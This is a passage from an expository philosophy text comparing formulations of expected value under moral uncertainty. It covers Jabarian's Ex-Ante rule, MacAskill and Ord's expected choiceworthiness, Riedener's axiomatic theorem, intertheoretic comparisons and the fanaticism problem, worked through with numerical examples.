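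The premiums must be calculated for the full prospect, because a valuation applied directly to an option reflects only the factual risk. Confiscation has no factual risk, so the option itself has a premium of zero under both theories. But an even chance of 4 or 0 has a premium of 1 under both, so the quantitative version requires a penalty of 1.

In the first of two theorems connecting the principles with the formulations, Jabarian proves that Ex-Ante satisfies both versions of the unanimity principle and that each of the other three formulations can violate both. Ex-Post can violate them because it never penalises risk. Standard does not penalise an option like confiscation, whose outcome is certain but whose value is not. For Reverse, the proof uses an agent who is certain of one risk-averse valuation, as in the coin-toss example above.

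The other theorem gives the exact size of Ex-Ante's penalty:

Ex-Ante's premium for a = Σ Pr(v) × (v's premium for p_a).

The Ex-Post score is the average of p_a, and the Ex-Ante score is the credence-weighted average of v(p_a). Since the credences sum to 1, the difference between the two scores is the credence-weighted average of the valuations' premiums. Jabarian concludes that Ex-Ante satisfies the impartiality principle if one interprets an impartial compromise as a linear average.

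These theorems do not show that Ex-Ante is the only acceptable rule. A rule that takes the lowest v(p_a) among the credible valuations also satisfies both versions of the unanimity principle, because when all premiums are equal, the lowest value has the same premium as the rest. It satisfies the Value-Prospect Principle too. Only the linear reading of impartiality selects the average, and that reading is Ex-Ante's formula written in terms of premiums. Jabarian regards the linear average as the most natural choice but does not insist on it.

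### Could one adjust Standard Expectationalism instead?

An agent who dislikes normative risk might keep the values v(a) that options have under her theories and combine them more cautiously than by averaging. Jabarian argues that this can't work, because v(a) does not contain enough information. In his example, an option has two equally likely outcomes, worth 7 and 3 under one theory and 3 and −1 under the other. Under both theories, the risk lowers the option's value by 1, so it is worth 4 under one and 0 under the other, the same as confiscation. Any rule that uses only these two numbers must treat the two options alike. But their full prospects differ, since the new option yields 7 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability 1/4.

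In Yaari's model, if both theories multiply each improvement by the square of its chance, they assign a value of −1 + 4 × (3/4)² + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.5 to the new option's full prospect and 1 to confiscation's. Ex-Ante therefore ranks the new option above confiscation, although each theory values the two options equally.

This creates a problem for Ex-Ante that Jabarian does not discuss. Suppose confiscation becomes slightly better, worth 4.1 under one theory and 0.1 under the other. Both theories now rank it above the new option. But its full prospect is worth only 0.1 + 4 × (1/2)² = 1.1, so Ex-Ante still ranks the new option first, and the agent would be choosing an option that she is certain is worse.

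If every theory assigns one option a higher value than another, Standard Expectationalism does too, since raising every number in a weighted average raises the average. Standard therefore preserves agreement about which option is better but can fail to preserve agreement about risk, and Ex-Ante does the reverse. Agreement about the options seems harder to give up, because the agent wants to know which option to choose and all her theories rank the same one higher.

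### Does an attitude to factual risk apply to moral theories?

The unanimity principle moves from the theories' agreement about factual risk to a conclusion about normative risk. Whether this step is justified depends on why the theories are risk-averse. A theory might rate the drug lower because it puts Bob in danger of a terrible side effect. That reason doesn't apply to confiscation, which puts nobody in such danger, since everyone knows that Bob and Claire will recover and Ann will not. But if a theory is risk-averse because it holds that any gambling with value is wrong, the source of the gamble seems irrelevant, and the principle is much more plausible.

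The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised a related worry about Harsanyi's observer in 1968. As Grant and colleagues note, he remarked that merging the identity lottery with the outcome lottery combines the risk attitudes of more than one person. The observer may adopt a person's attitude to the risks in that person's life, but she faces the identity lottery as herself. Similarly, an agent may defer to a moral theory on how to treat the risk of a vaccine's side effects without deferring to it on how to treat the risk that the theory is false.

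Jabarian replies that neutrality to normative risk also needs a justification. He thinks it begs the question to be neutral to normative risk while being certain that one should be averse to factual risk. He considers risk-impartiality a natural default, at least until someone argues convincingly for a particular attitude, so the defence is conditional.

This is a fair reply to anyone who takes neutrality for granted. If moral theories have no bearing on normative risk, they do not support neutrality towards it either. Defenders of Standard Expectationalism need an independent argument for neutrality, such as Riedener's axiomatic one. But the reply does not establish that the theories' attitudes apply to normative risk. An agent could have her own attitude to normative risk and combine the values v(a) accordingly. Jabarian's objection to such rules assumes that only the full value prospect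 matters, but someone who distinguishes the two sources of risk denies this.

### Agents who are unsure about risk itself

Most people who think about risk aversion are probably unsure whether it is correct. The 2021 article left open what impartiality requires of them, and the thesis uses its premium formula to answer that question. If an agent has credence 0.7 in a valuation with a premium of 1 and credence 0.3 in a vNM-type valuation, Ex-Ante's premium is 0.7. The premium rises with her credence in risk aversion, which seems sensible.

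The formula gives stranger results when the theories also disagree about which options are risky. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories. A risk-neutral theory values two equally likely outcomes at 4 and 0, while a risk-averse theory values both at 2. Neither theory lowers the option's value for risk, since the first is risk-neutral and the second assigns both outcomes the same value. Both theories therefore value the option at 2, and so does Standard.

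The full prospect, however, gives 4 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. The risk-neutral theory assigns it 2. If the risk-averse theory follows Yaari's model, it assigns 2 × (3/4)² + 2 × (1/4)² = 1.25. Ex-Ante averages these to get 1.625, so it would rank the option below a sure outcome worth 1.9 under both theories. The average is below 2 because Ex-Ante applies the risk-averse theory's risk aversion to differences in value that exist only under the risk-neutral theory.

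Averaging is also neutral towards one kind of normative risk, the risk of being wrong about risk aversion itself. If one theory assigns 1 to a full prospect and another assigns 1.8, Ex-Ante gives it 1.4, with no deduction for doubt about which value is right. Jabarian warns that a further deduction could count the same risk twice and make the agent more risk-averse than any of her theories. The agent would be more risk-averse than both theories here if the overall value fell below 1. A smaller deduction, to 1.3 for example, would keep it between the two theories' values, so the warning does not rule that out. Jabarian allows that other ways of combining the values may be defensible if they avoid counting risk twice.

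## How does the theory relate to expected choiceworthiness and to comparisons between moral theories?

Most philosophers know Standard Expectationalism as "maximise expected choiceworthiness". In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord define an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Each theory an agent finds credible assigns choiceworthiness to her options, and the rule is to choose an option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by her credence in each theory. MacAskill and Ord defend this rule only for theories that measure differences in choiceworthiness on comparable scales.

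In one of their examples, a doctor has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is sure that welfare should be added up, but has credence 1/2 that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing and 1/2 that it counts as much as Anne's. Their welfare figures give these averages:

| | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Average |
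|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vial to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Whole vial to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, yet it seems the obvious choice. An agent who follows her most credible theory, or who picks the option most likely to be permissible, would never split it. MacAskill and Ord also object that following the most credible theory makes the verdict depend on how one counts theories. An agent with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival would follow utilitarianism, but if she distinguished two versions of utilitarianism and gave each 0.3, she would follow the rival. They object to picking the option most likely to be permissible because it can lead an agent through a series of swaps to an option that all her theories rank below the one she started with.

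Dietrich and Jabarian's distinction between formulations of expected value does not affect the case against these rival rules. Suppose the doctor uses Ex-Ante Expectationalism, and both her theories multiply each improvement by the square of its chance, as in the risk-averse version of Yaari's model. Splitting the vial then scores 49 + 49 × (1/2)² = 61.25, compared with 50 for treating Anne and 25 for treating Charlotte.

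### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The vial example shows that the size of the stakes matters, but not that averaging is the right way to account for it. MacAskill and Ord defend averaging by arguing that expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, and that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. Nobody uses a separate decision theory for uncertainty about biology, so they think it would be arbitrary to use one for morality.

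It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should have credence 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

MacAskill and Ord's best example is Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is factual, or about what makes something a person, which is moral. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different treatment, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which they find bizarre.

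MacAskill and Ord assume neutrality towards risk only to keep the exposition simple. They are open to the risk-weighted version of expected utility theory defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent may give unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. Their main claim is that one should maximise risk-weighted choiceworthiness if and only if risk-weighted utility is correct for factual uncertainty.

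Their argument therefore fits Standard Expectationalism poorly when theories are risk-averse. In the medical case, the drug's value under Standard is 1 lower than confiscation's only because the doubt about the drug is factual. An agent in Sophie's position would have to find out the source of her doubt before she could evaluate the option. Of the four main formulations, only Ex-Post and Ex-Ante treat factual and normative doubt alike.

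MacAskill and Ord's examples don't show this because none of them involves factual uncertainty. Each option in them has only one outcome, so v(a) equals v(x) and Standard always agrees with Ex-Post. MacAskill and Ord also set aside uncertainty about which decision theory is correct, which includes at least some of the doubts about risk that Dietrich and Jabarian allow.

Philosophers discussing the analogy have since listed Dietrich and Jabarian among its supporters, alongside MacAskill and Ord. This overstates their support, since the article does not defend any way of maximising expected value. No one seems to have published a reply to the article's question about formulations, and the fullest later treatment is Jabarian's thesis.

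### Riedener's theorem

MacAskill and Ord argue by analogy and from cases, whereas Riedener (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Axiological Uncertainty*, derives an expected-value formula from axioms. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, gives a simpler version that takes the probabilities of theories as given. Both works deal with axiologies, theories about what is morally better or worse, not about what one is obliged to do.

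The theorem has three conditions:

- Each axiology's ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The overall ranking, which takes account of both kinds of uncertainty, satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking respects agreement among the axiologies. If two options are equally good on every credible axiology, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition, with theories in the place of people.

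If these hold, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to every world and represents all the rankings at once. The overall ranking follows

Σ a(x, v)u(x, v), summing over the worlds,

where a(x, v) is the probability of the world (x, v) under option a. The ranking of a single axiology follows the same numbers, averaged over the worlds in which that axiology is correct. Riedener gives probabilities directly to worlds instead of multiplying a(x) by Pr(v), so the framework can represent outcomes that are evidence about value, such as the ethics commission's verdict. It builds on state-dependent utility theory, with axiologies as the states. The Pareto condition ties the utilities in each state to the axiology that is correct there.

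The mathematics so far does not establish that u measures value. Ordinary language does not settle what it means for one improvement to be 3.7 times as great as another, so we have to choose a meaning, and Riedener chooses the one that makes u the measure of value. On this definition, two differences in value are equal if they count equally when we weigh up lotteries, and the formula gives the expected value of the outcome.

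With this definition, the theorem can't be used to choose among Dietrich and Jabarian's four formulations. The definition makes every valuation of vNM type, and by their Theorem 3 the formulations then agree. The theorem's formula looks like Ex-Post, but it could equally be written as Standard, Ex-Ante or Reverse. Riedener's definition also rules out the square-root valuation, because it counts the root as the real value.

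Someone who agrees with Sen that vNM utility need not measure value can accept the three conditions and reject the definition. For this person, the theorem bears on the formulations and is awkward for Standard. Suppose both theories in the medical case average square roots, and add a policy that is the mirror image of confiscation, worth 0 on the utilitarian theory and 4 on the property theory. Suppose also that doing nothing is worth 1.5 on both theories. Standard gives confiscation and the new policy a value of 2 each, so it ranks both above doing nothing.

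Independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, requires that if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. Applied twice, the axiom implies that a coin toss between the two policies is also better than doing nothing. But under each theory, the toss is an even chance of 4 or 0 and has a value of 1. Standard therefore assigns the toss a value of 1 and ranks it below doing nothing, which violates the axiom.

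Ex-Ante gives 1 to both policies and to the toss. In this example it satisfies all three conditions, because it ranks options by their average square root over all the worlds. Ex-Post and Reverse violate the Pareto condition, because they can recommend a gamble to an agent whose only theory ranks it lower. But this support for Ex-Ante is narrow. If one theory averages square roots and the other is of vNM type, Ex-Ante violates Independence too. If a theory follows Yaari's model, its own ranking violates Independence and the theorem does not apply to it.

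Riedener also uses Independence to argue against aversion to normative risk. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories. One option is worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, and another is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. If she averages the square roots of these values, the options score about 2.8 and 2.7. But a coin toss between them is worth about 15 on each theory, so it scores about 3.9. She therefore prefers the toss to the better of the two options, although it might leave her with the worse one, and Independence forbids this preference. Riedener grants that one could instead treat such examples as evidence against the axiom, and someone who sees the toss as a fair compromise between the theories may well do so.

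### What each formulation has to compare

Two theories can each measure value precisely without sharing a unit. Utilitarianism may imply that saving ten people is twice as good as saving five, and a theory of property rights may imply that one theft is twice as bad as another. This doesn't imply that either theft is worse under the property rights theory than letting five people die is under utilitarianism. Riedener quotes the philosopher Edward Gracely, who called such comparisons "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thought that we can't sensibly average the units of most axiologies.

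MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have a demanding duty to help the global poor. His view differs from common-sense morality only in the importance of giving, so we can use everything else as a common scale and say that giving matters more on Singer's view. Likewise, a utilitarian theory that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare assigns the same value to everyone else's welfare as ordinary utilitarianism does. MacAskill and Ord admit that there may be no plausible comparison between total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. But they defend the rule only for theories that can be compared, so they don't need every pair of theories to be comparable.

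Dietrich and Jabarian's formulations differ in which comparisons between theories they need. A unit comparison relates differences in value, as in "this change matters twice as much on theory A as that change on theory B". A level comparison relates absolute amounts of value, as in "this outcome is as good on theory A as on theory B". Dietrich and Jabarian note that Standard Expectationalism needs only unit comparisons. Adding a constant k to every value under a valuation v raises every option's Standard score by Pr(v)k, so no ranking changes.

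They give no example, but extending the medical case shows why this matters. Adding 4 to every value under the property theory leaves every difference within that theory the same, so if levels have no meaning across theories, the result is the same theory in different numbers. Confiscation is now worth 4 on both theories. The drug is still worth 1 on the utilitarian theory, but is now worth 5 on the property theory, where it offers an even chance of 8 or 4. To evaluate mixed prospects, we can assume that both theories follow the risk-averse version of Yaari's model, which fits the original numbers.

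- **Standard** gives confiscation 4 and the drug 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3.
- **Ex-Post** gives confiscation 4. The drug's four worlds are worth 4, 0, 8 and 4, so it also gets 4.
- **Ex-Ante** gives confiscation 4, because its full prospect is now 4 for certain. The drug's full prospect is 8 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. Both theories value this at 4 × (3/4)² + 4 × (1/4)² = 2.5.
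- **Reverse** gives confiscation 4. Without the side effect, the drug's outcome is worth 8 or 4 with equal chance, which both theories value at 5. With the side effect, it is worth 4 or 0, which they value at 1. The average is 3.

| | Before: confiscation, drug | After: confiscation, drug |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Ex-Post | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Ex-Ante | 1, 1 | 4, 2.5 |
| Reverse | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

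Standard keeps its gap of 1 and Ex-Post keeps its tie. Ex-Ante moves from a tie to ranking confiscation above the drug, and Reverse switches from the drug to confiscation. Any other risk-averse valuations would produce the same two changes, because Ex-Ante and Reverse both value the drug below its expected value, which is now 4, while confiscation no longer carries any risk. Confiscation was risky before only because the two theories placed it at different levels.

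This is a weakness of Ex-Ante Expectationalism. It requires an agent to be averse to normative risk, and the amount of that risk depends on level comparisons, which are at least as hard to justify as unit comparisons. If there is no fact about whether confiscation is as good on the property theory as on the utilitarian one, there is no fact about how risky it is. One could try to fix the levels by giving some reference outcome the value zero on every theory, but the ranking would then depend on which outcome was chosen.

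Riedener's theorem yields level comparisons as well as unit comparisons, but it requires the overall ranking to cover some odd prospects. For example, the ranking must compare an animal benefiting when a theory that values this is certainly true with a person benefiting when a different theory is certainly true. Nobody chooses between such prospects, since an agent's choice doesn't change which theory is likely to be true. The approach also derives the comparisons from the overall ranking. This may explain what the comparisons mean, but it is little help to someone who needs them to work out the ranking.

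All four formulations still require the moral theories' values to be in comparable units. In the original medical case, multiplying every value under the property theory by 10 raises the drug's Standard score from 1 to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10 = 5.5. Confiscation's score stays at 2, because confiscation is worth 0 on that theory, so Standard now recommends the drug.

When theories only rank options, an agent needs a different kind of rule. MacAskill has proposed a version of the Borda count, a voting method. An option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the agent weights these scores by her credences. In Jabarian's illustration, theories with credences 0.7 and 0.3 rank three options in opposite orders. The option ranked first by the more credible theory gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8, and the others get 0 and −0.8. The Borda count needs no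 comparisons of value, but it treats trivial and vital preferences alike.

### Objections to taking an expectation at all

Some objections apply to every formulation. Dietrich and Jabarian cite Christian Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018) as criticising the use of precise credences and of certain kinds of measurement and comparison. Tarsney argues, however, that theories with enough principles in common can be compared precisely. This helps an agent who is unsure how much weight to give equality more than one who is torn between Kant and utilitarianism. Dietrich and Jabarian also think that comparisons are easier to justify among similar theories.

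Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of decision under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. In Dietrich and Jabarian's model the expectation always exists, because they assume a finite list of comparable valuations, which makes every formula a finite sum of real numbers. Côté's result challenges this assumption, so a defender of the model has to explain why such a list acceptably represents what an agent believes. The result gives no reason to prefer one of the four formulations to another.

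The most familiar objection to expected choiceworthiness is that a theory with very high stakes can dominate the decision even if the agent hardly believes it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right room contains a person who will die without help. The left room has four residents, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which values the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has credence 0.01 in a deontological theory, which values them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the utilitarian theory favours the left.

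Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their formal definition, maximising expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to this as a rule can be. They propose alternatives, including one that ranks options by the credence-weighted median of their values and is not vulnerable. With two theories, though, the median is the value given by the more credible one. An agent following this rule with credence 0.51 in a theory on which an act is best by a small margin, and 0.49 in a theory on which it is gravely wrong, would perform the act, which seems a worse result than the robot's. MacAskill and Ord use a similar case to argue that a decision rule must take stakes into account.

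MacAskill and Ord reply mainly that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. Someone with a tiny credence in an infinitely good heaven faces it too, and whatever solves it there should also solve it for moral theories. They also argue that the problem depends partly on how one compares theories. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by lying. We could assume that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about how bad the lie is, instead of about the value of a life. Saving the ten is then 100 times as important on utilitarianism as avoiding the lie is on either theory, so on utilitarianism lying is better by 99 times the badness of the lie. If Doug divides his credence between the two ways of comparing the theories, he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. MacAskill and Ord concede that it seems more natural to assume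 the theories agree about the value of a life.

Switching to Ex-Ante Expectationalism can make the problem worse. If the robot's four values are certain under their theories, and both theories follow the risk-averse version of Yaari's model, the left room gets −10,000 + 9,999 × 0.99² ≈ −199.98 and the right room gets −1,000 + 998 × 0.99² ≈ −21.86. The right room's lead doubles from about 89 to about 178 because a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the unlikely disaster, and here only the theory she barely believes predicts a disaster.
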